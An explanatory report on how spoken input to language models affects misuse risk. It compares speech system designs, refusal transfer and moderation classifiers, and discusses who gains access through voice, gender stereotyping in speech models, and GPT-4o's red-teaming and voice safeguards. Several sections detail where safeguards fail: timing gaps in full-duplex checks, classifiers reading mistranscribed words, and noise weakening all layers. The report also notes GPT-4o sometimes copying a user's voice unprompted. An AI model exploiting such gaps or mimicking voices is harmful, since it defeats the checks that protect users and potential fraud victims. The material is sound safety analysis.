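# Spoken Input to Language Models and the Barrier to Misuse

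## How language models take spoken input, and why that might ease misuse

A speech model is a language model system that accepts spoken input. The user talks through an app, a toy or an ordinary telephone line, and the system answers, usually aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, although that figure includes people who only dictate their messages.

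Misuse here means using a model for harm that its developer forbids, such as fraud or getting help with a weapon. Speech might make misuse easier than it is with a text-only model, because some people can speak but not type, and because developers built most of their safeguards for typed text. How much easier, if at all, depends on what reaches the model when somebody speaks and on where a developer can still place a check.

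### Refusal training and moderation classifiers

After its first training, on huge amounts of text, a language model will continue almost anything, including harmful instructions. In refusal training, which comes later, the developer gives the model many sample requests with good and bad replies, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it declines the forbidden requests and still answers the rest. The model learns to refuse from these examples, not from a list of banned questions, so it may answer an equally harmful request that looks unlike the examples. This is the reason to worry about spoken requests. Refusal transfer is the extent to which a model trained to refuse harmful typed requests also refuses them when spoken.

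A moderation classifier is a separate program that checks inputs or outputs for disallowed content and can block them. OpenAI's classifier for developers returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as harassment, self-harm or advice on committing crimes. The developer decides what score to act on. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones. Even a polite refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. The classifier accepts text and images but not audio, so speech must be transcribed before it can be checked.

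Developers use these safeguards in layers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth, in which another layer may hold if one fails. As a hypothetical example, if refusal training let through 20% of harmful requests and the classifier missed a quarter of those, 5% would get past both.

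### The cascaded system

Suppose a man asks, in a hurried whisper and with a dog barking behind him, "How do I open a front door without the key?" In *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) separate the words in speech from cues beyond the words, such as emotion and speaking style, and from the surroundings, such as background noise. A locked-out tenant and a burglar could use the same words. The whisper might help distinguish them, but a tenant might also whisper to avoid waking a baby.

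In a cascaded system, a voice activity detector waits for a silence long enough to suggest that the user has finished speaking. Speech recognition software then turns the question into text. The language model receives this text just as if the user had typed it and writes an answer, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models in this way, and most deployed systems still use this design, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026).

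Transcribing speech before it reaches the language model removes cues such as a whisper or a dog in the background. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap towards Superhuman Speech Understanding using Large Language Models*, see this as the design's main weakness, because emphasis and emotion often determine what a speaker means. Transcription errors also carry over into the model's answer. If the software writes "front store" for "front door", the model will answer a question about a shop.

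The cascade is convenient for safety, though, because text exists at two points, before the language model runs and before the synthesiser speaks, and any classifier made for typed chat works at both. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* suggests running policy checks on the transcript before the model responds and producing speech only from an approved answer. Refusal training also applies unchanged, since the model receives only text. The classifier reads the same transcript as the model, so any transcription error affects both.

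### The end-to-end model

An end-to-end model processes the sound itself. In the common turn-based version, the system still waits for a silence. *People Making Conversation* (2026) gives the default length as half a second for both OpenAI's GPT Realtime and the automatic detection in Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system then converts the recording into an internal numerical form that the language model uses directly, with no separate transcription. The model therefore receives the whispering, the hurry and the barking as well as the words. It then generates its reply, in many systems as sound.

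The model may not use them, however. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three open-weight end-to-end models (ones whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), item by item, with cascades built around the same language models. On sorting news stories by topic, the model Ultravox and its matching cascade agreed almost completely, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both got a story wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa could also read words of the transcript off Ultravox's internal layers, so the model was in effect producing something like a transcript internally.

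The results for the other models were less clear-cut. Qwen2-Audio diverged from its cascade even on simple sentiment, but did no better. All three open-weight models scored below the strongest cascade at recognising emotion, where access to the sound ought to help. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat that cascade at spotting sarcasm, 68% to 60%, but Billa had no matching cascade for Gemini, so the gain may come from the voice or from a stronger language model. These models are also small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026.

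If a model forms a transcript internally, refusals learned from typed requests would probably carry over fairly well to speech, because the transcript resembles those requests. If it processes speech in some other way, the refusals may not carry over as well. Billa tested topics, sentiment, reasoning and emotion, but not harmful requests, so the results give a reason to expect differences between models, but their refusals would still have to be measured.

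Moderating this design with a classifier is harder because the model answers without first producing a transcript of the user's speech. Developers can get a transcript from separate speech recognition, but OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the documentation for a software library, warns that it can arrive after the model has started to answer and is best treated as a "rough guide" to what the user said. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example from an insurance call in which the speech recognition wrote "I had otoo accident", while the voice model correctly understood an auto accident. That error is harmless, but it shows that a classifier can judge different words from the ones the model acts on, which can't happen in a cascade because both receive the same transcript.

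Developers can work around the timing problem by holding back the model's reply until a check on the input has finished, though this adds a pause. They can also check the output. By default, the OpenAI library runs a developer's checks on the transcript of the reply every 100 characters. Because speaking a sentence takes longer than generating it, the check can often cut the reply off before the user hears the bad part.

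Another option is to check the sound as well as the words. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, combined a checker for sounds and voices (a child's voice, a celebrity's voice, gunfire) with a checker for the transcript, because some risks can't be detected from the words alone. Averaged over seven test sets, the combined system labelled 87% of samples correctly, against 74% for the general-purpose model Gemini 3 acting as judge. The gap slightly overstates AudioGuard's advantage. Three of the seven sets were the researchers' own, and a sample counted as correct only if the labels for both the sound and the words were right, so a low score doesn't mean that harmful words went undetected. Speed is the more practical problem. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per sample and Gemini 3 took 3.2, and users would notice either delay in a conversation where half a second of silence already marks the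 end of a turn.

### The full-duplex model

A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, so it can say "uh-huh" while the user is talking, and the user can interrupt it. In late 2025 most speech models were still turn-based, according to *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025). GPT-Live, which OpenAI made the standard voice of ChatGPT in July 2026, is full-duplex.

*RetroThinker* (2026) describes how Moshi, an earlier full-duplex model, works. Moshi cuts sound into pieces of 80 milliseconds. At every step it processes three streams in parallel: the user's sound, the text of its own words, and its own sound. It predicts the next piece of its text and then the sound to go with it. A three-second question covers about 38 steps, and the model can start talking at any of them. *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (Chen and Yu, 2025), a survey of full-duplex systems,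 gives a limit of 200 milliseconds for computing each response.

When the man at the door says "How do I open a front door", a full-duplex model may begin a friendly reply about handles and hinges and still be speaking when he adds "without the key". In the other designs, an input check relies on a moment when the question is complete and the answer hasn't started. A full-duplex conversation may never have that moment, so the check has to judge fragments or run behind the conversation. Chen and Yu count this among the field's unsolved problems, saying that very fast responses create risks that call for filtering in real time.

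Checking the output involves a similar trade-off, which *SentGuard* (2026) describes for text models. A classifier that runs after every token (a word or a piece of one) can react soonest, but it needs many runs and often judges unfinished sentences. A classifier that runs once on the whole reply has the full context, but only after the user has received the reply. *SentGuard* compromises by checking at the end of each sentence. In speech, the user may have heard part of a harmful sentence by then. Moshi's text stream provides text for a classifier to read, but it runs in step with the sound, so the classifier gets little of the head start that a turn-based model offers.

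Whether a system is full-duplex depends on timing and doesn't determine what information reaches the language model. The system in *DuplexCascade* is a cascade, so its language model receives only text, but it splits the conversation into very short turns so that the user can still interrupt. A developer who wants fluent conversation therefore doesn't strictly have to give the model the user's voice.

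### Four possible changes

The claim that speech eases misuse bundles together four possible changes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

Spoken input may let more people use the model, including small children and people who cannot type or read well. Any of the designs has this effect, but so does the dictation key on a phone keyboard, which turns a text-only model into something close to a cascaded system. A speech model therefore adds fewer new users than the number of people who prefer to speak.

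A model may refuse spoken requests less often than written ones. Apart from transcription errors, there is little reason to expect this in a cascaded system, but it is a real concern for end-to-end models. Full-duplex models have the further problem that the classifier is less well placed to catch misuse.

A speech model can also act where a text-only model could not, especially on phone calls. A text-only model could write a swindler's script, but a voice agent (a speech model that holds a conversation and can use tools) could read it to the victim and respond to what the victim says. The OpenAI library can attach a model to a phone call, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced the release of its full-duplex model to outside developers for voice apps and business use. Refusals are of limited help on a call because an honest bank clerk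 would also say many of the sentences used in a fraud. Checks on the agent's actions may help more. OpenAI advises developers to check what an agent passes to its tools and to require human approval before sensitive steps. Both measures work however the model receives speech, but neither helps if the developer is the swindler.

Finally, the model receives vocal cues, the information a voice carries beyond the words, and somebody can misuse those directly. He and colleagues point out that a voice can reveal age, gender, emotional state and identity. Someone other than the speaker could exploit this, such as a company that runs a job interview line and wants to learn things about applicants that it has no right to ask. The same cues can also protect people, as when a system detects a child's voice and applies stricter rules. The language model in a cascaded system doesn't receive these cues,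 so it can't be used to exploit them or to protect people with them.

### A formula for the size of the effect

A simple product helps to compare these changes:

successful misuses = people with access × share who try × attempts each × share of attempts that get through

New users raise the first factor, and weaker refusals raise the last. Phone calls could raise the number of attempts, since software can place calls continuously. A company's misuse of vocal cues doesn't fit the formula well, because the people with access are the victims, so it needs to be counted separately.

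All the numbers in the table are invented. In every row 1 person in 1,000 tries to misuse the model and makes 10 attempts.

| Invented case | People with access | Attempts that get through | Successful misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 1,000,000 | 5% | 500 |
| More users, same refusals | 1,200,000 | 5% | 600 |
| Same users, weaker refusals | 1,000,000 | 7% | 700 |
| More users and weaker refusals | 1,200,000 | 7% | 840 |

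The total rises from 500 to 840, an increase of 68%. The extra users alone would add 100 misuses, the weaker refusals alone would add 200, and the combination of the two adds the other 40. The weaker refusals add more because going from 5% to 7% multiplies the successes by 1.4, while having 20% more users multiplies them by 1.2. A two-point rise matters more when the starting rate is lower. Going from 50% to 52% would add only 4% more successes. The rate can also reach 7% without the safeguards collapsing. In the earlier example, where refusal training let 20% through, the classifier would only have to miss 35% of those instead of 25%.

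The bottom row assumes everybody speaks. If half of the attempts are still typed, at the old 5%, the average is 6% and the total drops to 720. Someone set on misuse may choose whichever input method is refused less often, which pushes the total back up towards 840.

The estimate's least certain assumption is that new users try to misuse the model as often as existing ones. People who come to a model because they can't type may be much less inclined to misuse it, or a particular group of them may be more inclined. The total is 700 if the 200,000 new users never try, 770 if they try half as often as existing users, and 980 if they try twice as often.

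## Who gains access when people can speak instead of type

To use a text chatbot, a person has to type a question and read the answer. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) name limited literacy, motor impairments and having only a mobile device as barriers to using one. They cite a figure of 739 million adults with limited literacy, 77% of them in sub-Saharan Africa and Central or Southern Asia. In a University of Michigan poll they also cite, 51% of older adults used voice assistants such as Alexa, about twice the share who used text chatbots. Speech also gives access to children who can't yet read.

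Most other people who talk to a chatbot, such as commuters, could have typed, so they don't count as additional users.

### What people say they would do

Holtermann and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults, half of them aged 60 or over, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a third (34%) said they would use chatbots more if voice were available, and 91% could name at least one benefit of speaking. The most common benefits were speed compared with typing (56%) and having their hands free (23%), both of which are benefits for people who can type.

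Respondents who used a chatbot every day were the keenest on voice, with 47.9% expecting it to make them use the chatbot more. At least 23% of every group expected the same. People who had never used a chatbot were the most likely to see no benefit in speaking to one, and 18.6% of those who used one every few months thought voice would make them use it less.

These numbers are a poor guide to how many people speech would bring in. Respondents filled in a written online questionnaire in their native English, so hardly anyone in the sample can have struggled to read. The researchers also balanced the sample by how often people used chatbots, so 34% isn't an estimate for American adults in general. The question asked what people would do if chatbots such as ChatGPT "offered a way to use it via voice", but ChatGPT already did. Anyone who answered "more" either didn't know about the feature or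 hadn't bothered to use it.

Still, the survey allows a rough upper estimate. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), an interview study of people who don't use chatbots, cites a Pew Research Center finding that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. (Holtermann and colleagues misreport this as two-thirds having used it.) If 23% of those non-users took it up because of voice, that would add 15% of the population to the 34% who had already tried it, or about 45% more users. The true effect is probably far smaller, since voice was already available and these people still hadn't used ChatGPT.

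Typing is only one of several obstacles to using a chatbot. *Attention to Non-Adopters* reports that some people may struggle with typing and with reading on a screen, and that long-winded answers put off people who speak English as a second language. But *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italian users and non-users, distinguishes people who lack the skills to use a chatbot from people who have looked at chatbots and see no use for them. Speech input may help people who lack the skills, but it does little for someone who wants help with housework or caring for a relative and doubts that a chatbot can provide it.

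Speech can also deter people from using chatbots. Holtermann and colleagues asked people whether they would still use voice if they learned that a chatbot inferred personal attributes, such as gender or age, from their speech and adjusted its answers. Overall, 43.6% said they would avoid such a system. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (42.8%) than among daily users (8.3%), so the practice, if people knew about it, would deter those whom voice is supposed to bring in.

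### Who speaks to chatbots now

The best current figure for voice use is the 150 million people a week that OpenAI reported in July 2026, which includes dictation. The company lists the uses as hands-free help, language practice, bedtime stories and chatting on the way to work. None of these suggests that the users were unable to type, and OpenAI doesn't report how many were.

Price may have kept some people from using voice models. Voice generally costs more to run than text, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its costs had fallen enough to offer the new voice models to free users at launch. That helps people who can't pay, but they still need a smartphone or computer and an internet connection.

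Services designed for people with little literacy often use an ordinary phone line. *FormBharo* (2026) describes such a service for rural India, where many people who qualify for benefit programmes can't fill in the application. More than half of the women in the poorest fifth of the population cannot read, so health workers enrol people one conversation at a time. FormBharo holds that conversation by phone. A language model picks out the answers for the form and ends the call once every field is filled.

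Farm advice services work similarly. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that the most common arrangement combines WhatsApp or an app for farmers with smartphones and a telephone line, which uses a cascaded system, for those with basic phones. Users may still need human help. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026) describes a field trial of AI phone interviews and other survey methods in four rural Indian districts, where 21 local volunteers each assisted 15 of the 315 participants.

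Services like these reach people who cannot use text, but they offer very little to misuse. A caller to FormBharo can give false answers, but this was also possible on paper. Wider access would add much risk of misuse only if the new users had a general-purpose chatbot, and there is little evidence that large numbers of people with low literacy are using those by voice.

### Dictation came first

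A more basic objection to crediting speech models with new users is that people could already dictate to text-only models, and not just with a phone keyboard. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex accept dictated instructions. Dictation tools such as Typeless use a separate language model to tidy up what the user said before sending it.

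The strength of the objection depends on the barrier. For someone who reads well but has a motor impairment or finds a phone keyboard fiddly, dictation already solves most of the problem, and a speech model adds convenience. Dictation does much less for someone who can't read, because the answer still arrives as text. That person needs the reply read aloud, preferably without having to find a button first. The Indian and farming services show that a cascaded system can do this as well as an end-to-end model can.

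How much spoken input widens access depends on whether people already have dictation. Most of the world's smartphone owners do, so among them speech mainly adds people who can't read, plus some who would find dictation too awkward to bother with. Where dictation isn't available, speech opens a text-only model to everyone who can't type.

### Worse results from spoken prompts

Speech is also clumsy for some kinds of work. A 3,000-word document takes 20 minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, and the listener can't skim it. Speech works even less well for code, because the exact characters matter. Hu and colleagues cite research in which speech recognition dropped underscores and replaced programming terms with similar-sounding words.

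Their own experiment measured how a model's accuracy changes when a question is in spoken form. They took written questions from six standard tests and had a language model rewrite them as a person might say them, with hesitations and false starts. Other versions imitated the output of dictation tools, and others contained typing errors, such as pressing a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. They gave every version to five open-weight models and compared each model's scores with its scores on the original questions.

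On average, the spoken versions lowered accuracy by 9.7% relative to the clean questions, and typing errors lowered it by 3.0%. Much of this threefold difference comes from one spoken version, which lowered accuracy by 24% by imitating a dictation tool that compresses the request. Without it, the average drop for the spoken versions is 6.8%, a little over twice the drop from typing errors. In arithmetic and coding, the spoken versions scored 6 to 7 percentage points below the typed ones, but on multiple-choice questions there was no difference.

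Accuracy on the conversational versions depended mainly on how many of the original question's words and word pieces survived. Deleting every "um" did not restore it. Neither did extra thinking time, at least in the one model tested with and without it. With the extra time, that model recovered almost completely from typing errors, but its loss on conversational questions shrank only from 6.4 points to 5.5.

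The experiment used no actual audio, so it left out the errors that speech recognition makes with real voices. The models were also small, and Hu and colleagues warn against applying the size of the losses to leading commercial assistants. Even at face value, the losses would hardly stop anyone. On one set of school arithmetic problems, the models averaged 72% on the clean questions and 66% on the conversational ones. A fraudster who wants a plausible story to tell a victim would not notice a drop like that, because no single story is the correct one.

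Long technical instructions are a bigger obstacle when the user has to follow them by ear. Users who can read will switch to the screen, but those who gained access through speech can't read and have to listen. So these new users get the least help with misuse that depends on code or lengthy procedures.

### The gap in ability is closing

The argument that speech is a weaker tool also holds only for now. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and spoken use on the same 278 customer service tasks, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. In the spoken version, a simulated customer talked to the agent, and a task counted as completed if the company's database ended up in the right state. GPT-5, a leading text model, completed 85% of the tasks. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise, varied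 accents and interruptions.

That was in March 2026. *𝜏-voice*, an update from Sierra, the company that developed the test, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026, while the best text models still score about 85%. On Artificial Analysis's *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which uses a newer version of the test, the August 2025 model scores 30.4%, Google's Gemini 4 Live 75.0% and the leading system, Phonic 1.1, 82.8%. The 85% for text isn't exactly comparable with these scores, because the test has changed and text models have improved too. Even so, most of the original gap has closed in a little over a year.

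Spoken reasoning has also improved. In Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*, GPT-4o correctly answered 92% of a set of reasoning questions given as text. The leaderboard lists a GPT-4o audio model at 54% on the spoken set and Gemini 4 Live at 98%.

Some of this progress comes from passing hard questions to a text model in the background, as OpenAI's GPT-Live does. According to Axios, OpenAI executives acknowledged that the earlier voice product was limited because it couldn't do this. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that on graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% and the voice mode it replaced scored 45.3%. On finding obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. With this design, people who speak get much of what they would get by typing.

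Other researchers are trying to reduce the loss of ability in the speech model itself. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* that developers usually build speech models from text models, and that the result often answers questions worse than the original. Their version gives the language model a transcript and a compact numerical summary of how the speaker sounded. It had the smallest gap between spoken and typed performance of the leading models they compared.

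The gap between speech and text hasn't closed everywhere. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, the voice agent that reached 67% on Sierra's tasks, completed only 49% of the tasks in Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues' *DuplexWorld* (2026), which covers banking, travel and guiding a pedestrian through a city. That was the best result among the five commercial systems tested, but without a text model's score on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from speech. The comparison is clearer among smaller open models. In one conversational task in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a text model shared with its partner 74% of the reasons it held, while full-duplex speech models shared 34–47%.

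Accents could matter more for access than any of these averages. Ray and colleagues found that varied accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 38% compared with clear audio, but barely lowered the score of Google's. They tested only synthetic voices speaking English. An English speaker with a familiar accent can expect speech to work nearly as well as text soon. These tests give much less reason to expect that for a Hindi speaker on a noisy phone line, who may have no usable alternative to speech.

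As the gap closes, the objection that speech is a poor tool for serious misuse gets weaker. Having to listen to code also becomes less of a problem if an agent can write and run the program itself and report only that it has finished. The remaining question is whether the people who gain access because of speech would want to misuse a model.

### More offenders or more victims

On the generous estimate of 45% more users, misuse would rise by 45% if the newcomers attempted it as often as existing users and succeeded at the same rate, but by only 4.5% if they attempted it a tenth as often. Holtermann and colleagues asked people about adoption and privacy, not misuse, so their survey doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

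Speech input probably gives few determined fraudsters access they lacked, because they already had a strong motive to get past the keyboard, by dictating or by asking an accomplice to type. But some swindlers read poorly, and an assistant that listens and answers aloud would help them more than it would help literate ones. Nobody appears to have counted how many such swindlers there are.

The claim that voice access could harm the new users themselves has better support. Holtermann and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that the people who would gain most from voice often know less about how AI works, which exposes them more to its harms. People who can't read have few ways to check what a chatbot tells them. If speech brings in many such users, the number of possible victims may grow faster than the number of offenders.

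Their main experiment tested for another harm to these users, gender stereotyping. They played eight speech models 1,370 recordings in which a woman and a man spoke the same words, with matched accents and similar ages. They then asked the models which of two terms described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", or "logical" or "emotional". Five of the eight models showed significant stereotyping. It was strongest in Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the odds of choosing the stereotypically male profession were 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. The models that were worst at recognising a speaker's gender showed little or no bias.

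Four of the models also received the same words in writing, after a typically male or female name. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.9 with voice to 1.3 with text. Voice produced more stereotyping than text in seven of the eight comparisons (four models, each tested on professions and on adjectives), although the difference in one of the seven could have been chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o Audio on professions, text produced clearly more stereotyping, with a ratio of 1.5 against 1.1 for voice.

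People don't normally ask a chatbot to choose a profession for a stranger in a recording, so the tendency shown in the experiment may have a smaller effect in real conversations. But the comparison with text could understate the difference, because most typed messages don't begin with the writer's name. When the researchers lowered the pitch of the highest voices to match the lowest ones, the significant differences between the two groups disappeared for adjectives, which is good evidence that the models were reacting to the sound.

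In many countries more women than men have limited literacy, so this bias would disproportionately affect the users who most need speech. A cascaded system would keep the pitch of their voices from the language model, but their words may still reveal their gender, as Hindi verbs often do.

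## The launch of GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024

GPT-4o is an end-to-end model, in which a single neural network processes text, sound and images. It responds to speech in 0.32 seconds on average, about as fast as a person. OpenAI demonstrated its Advanced Voice Mode a few months before August 2024, but by that August only a small group of early users had access, according to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024).

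A system card is a developer's description of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was the first detailed public account of the safeguards on a widely used end-to-end speech model. Newer models have since superseded GPT-4o, but the software developer Willison (2026) notes that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until GPT-Live replaced it.

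### Four phases of outside testing

From early March to late June 2024, more than 100 outside testers recruited by OpenAI tried to make GPT-4o misbehave. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. In the first phase, 10 people tested early versions that handled only one exchange at a time. In the second, 30 people tested versions with the first safeguards, in longer conversations and with images. In the third, 65 people tested improved safeguards, and in the fourth, 65 people talked in real time to near-final versions through the iPhone app, as ordinary users would. OpenAI asked the testers to concentrate on risks that audio adds, and they covered subjects including fraud, impersonation and identifying people by voice.

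Testers like these find kinds of failure but can't measure how often each happens, because they choose what to try and keep going when something works. OpenAI therefore used their findings to design tests it could score, and sometimes replayed their prompts in other voices. The multilingual prompts, for instance, showed that a classifier that checked the model's voice worked better in some languages than in others.

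### Typed tests read aloud

OpenAI converted its existing written safety tests into speech using Voice Engine, its software for generating voices. GPT-4o received each recorded request and answered in speech. OpenAI then scored a transcript of each answer with the same rule-based classifier it used for typed answers.

Both versions use the same wording, so a difference in scores can't come from one set of questions being harder. It could still come from how the model hears the request or how it speaks the answer. Voice Engine can also garble a request, especially one full of symbols or code. OpenAI left out or rewrote such requests, reasoning that people are unlikely to say them to a voice assistant.

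OpenAI reports two scores. "Not unsafe", the share of answers without forbidden content, was 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio, so 5% of answers were unsafe in text and 7% in audio. "Not over-refuse", the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse, was 0.81 for text and 0.82 for audio, so the model's general tendency to answer was about the same in both.

Two extra failures per hundred can matter. The invented example earlier used the same rates, and in it the weaker refusals alone led to 40% more successful misuses.

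The scores above come from the main text of OpenAI's PDF. The PDF's appendix and the main text of the web version contain a second set of scores, with no explanation for the difference.

| Where the scores appear | Unsafe answers per 100, text | Unsafe answers per 100, audio | Harmless requests refused per 100, text | Harmless requests refused per 100, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text of the PDF | 5 | 7 | 19 | 18 |
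| Web version and PDF appendix | 1 | 0 | 11 | 9 |

In the appendix, audio did at least as well as text in all six severe categories that OpenAI lists separately, including self-harm instructions and violent crime. Audio did better on non-violent crime, with no failures per hundred compared with three for text.

OpenAI doesn't report how many items the tests contained. The difference between 5% and 7% could easily be chance with 200 requests (10 failures against 14), but that would be very unlikely with 5,000 (250 against 350). Either way, refusal transfer was high for clear, synthetic speech. This result is for one model, and other end-to-end models, especially open-weight ones, need their own tests.

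These numbers don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, because people write safety tests to provoke bad answers, while most real users ask about recipes or homework. If 1 in 1,000 spoken requests were harmful and the model failed on 7% of those, it would give 70 unsafe answers per million requests, against 50 at the 5% rate for text. Real harmful requests may also be easier or harder to refuse than the test items, and people who are refused can rephrase and try again. The choice of items matters too. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the same voice mode scored only 0.74 on illicit behaviour in a test of real users' recordings, which OpenAI built around cases that the voice mode had handled badly.

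### Moderating both sides of the conversation

In addition to relying on refusals, OpenAI transcribed what the user and the model said, ran its existing text classifier over both transcripts, and blocked the output in certain high-severity categories. It had a stricter rule for erotic and violent speech, because hearing such material may affect people more than reading it. The system blocked the answer if the transcript of the user's request contained such language.

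Checking transcripts was an easy way to reuse a safeguard built for typed chat, and for many kinds of misuse it loses little. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, are dangerous because of their words, which the transcript includes. But "You have a lovely house" can be a compliment or a threat depending on the speaker's tone, which the transcript leaves out. A transcript also doesn't show that the user sounds like a child, or that the model has started to speak in a stranger's voice.

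OpenAI acknowledges that it did not design its measures against erotic and violent speech for sounds without words, such as moans, screams or gunshots, though there is some evidence that GPT-4o generally refuses to produce sound effects. OpenAI built separate filters to detect and block music, since a transcript of a song contains the lyrics but not the tune. During the limited early release, it also instructed the model not to sing at all.

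OpenAI also scored the safety tests from transcripts, so they have the same limitation. An acceptable sentence would count as safe even if the model read it in a menacing or seductive voice. The 0.93 for audio could therefore be too high for harassment or sexual content, where the delivery is part of the harm. It is probably about right for practical instructions.

### Preset voices

A model that generates sound directly can in principle speak in any voice. If users could upload a recording of somebody and have GPT-4o talk like that person, it would be well suited to impersonation fraud. OpenAI allowed only a few preset voices, which it had made with voice actors. The example answers used in training were all in the preset voice named in the system's instructions. While the model was talking, a separate classifier compared its voice with the approved one and cut off the output if they didn't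 match.

The classifier was needed even with honest users, because during testing the model rarely but occasionally copied the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, it bursts out with "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages, which users produce when they cough or use the app hands-free in a noisy car.

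In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false. Changes of voice are almost certainly rarer in real use than in the test, which would make the share of false alarms higher. OpenAI accepts that it may cut off more non-English conversations than necessary, and describes this as a problem of product quality.

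This safeguard has the best evidence behind it of any at the launch. It works on the sound itself, and it still works when the model's training fails. OpenAI has kept the approach in GPT-Live, which has nine predefined voices and blocks imitations of real people, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. The protection is narrow, because a swindler who can't imitate the victim's grandson with a preset voice can still use one to pose as a bank clerk, whose voice the victim doesn't know.

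### Questions about the speaker

Unlike a text-only model, GPT-4o accepts audio, so someone could give it a recording of an anonymous caller and ask who is speaking. OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests. The share it correctly refused rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one.

There are two exceptions. The model may name a speaker if the words in the recording do, for example because the speaker gives a name. It may also say where a famous quotation comes from. It should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln whoever reads it out, but refuse to identify a celebrity reading a random sentence. On requests it should answer, the model's accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so it still got 17% wrong. Its refusals were also less consistent than 0.98 suggests, at least when it was asked whether two recordings had the same speaker. *A Preliminary Exploration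 with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the refusal rate on this task depended heavily on the dataset.

OpenAI also wanted GPT-4o to refuse questions about a speaker's intelligence, religion or criminal record, because a recording offers no sound basis for an answer. The model could comment on an accent, but cautiously ("they sound like they have a British accent"). Its rate of correct behaviour on these requests rose from 0.60 to 0.84. This would have been the weakest of the barriers to a company that wanted to screen job applicants by voice.

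This training covers only the model's statements about a speaker. The speaker's voice can still affect the model's other answers, as Holtermann and colleagues found when they tested speech models for gender stereotypes.

### Synthetic speech and real rooms

Accents were another possible weak point, since a model might refuse a request in one accent and comply in another. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English-speaking voices from a wide range of countries and three of its preset voices, and found no difference in what the model refused. The test covered only English, so it doesn't show whether someone speaking Hausa or Tamil would get the same refusals.

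Synthetic speech is also cleaner than real users' speech, and OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may not represent differences in intonation and emotion, background noise, or several people talking at once. During testing, it found anecdotal evidence that the model was less safe when the audio was low-quality or had background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model, intentionally or not, while it was speaking. OpenAI gives no figures for these effects.

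These are normal conditions for a conversation in a car or a kitchen, so the scores from synthetic speech are best read as results for a quiet room. It is hard to say how much worse a noisy one would be. The drop could be larger than it looks from refusals alone, because noise also spoils the transcript that the moderation classifier reads. In the earlier example of layered safeguards, 5% of harmful requests got past both refusal training and the classifier. If noise meant that refusal training let through 30% instead of 20%, and that the classifier missed 40% of those instead of 25%, then 12% would get past both. (These numbers are invented, but the problem is general: layers give less protection when the same thing weakens all of them.)

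### The persuasion study

OpenAI also assessed GPT-4o for severe risks from hacking, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous action, and persuasion. It tested the voice mode only on persuasion and relied on text for the rest. This was a reasonable shortcut because GPT-4o reasoned better in text than in speech, and technical instructions are hard to follow by ear.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rates a model's persuasion risk as low if its content is about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and medium if it is as persuasive as typical human writing or a one-to-one conversation with a random person. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o's voice low and its text just above the threshold for medium.

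OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's text by measuring how far its articles and chatbots shifted people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were not more persuasive than the human ones overall, but they were in 3 of 12 comparisons.

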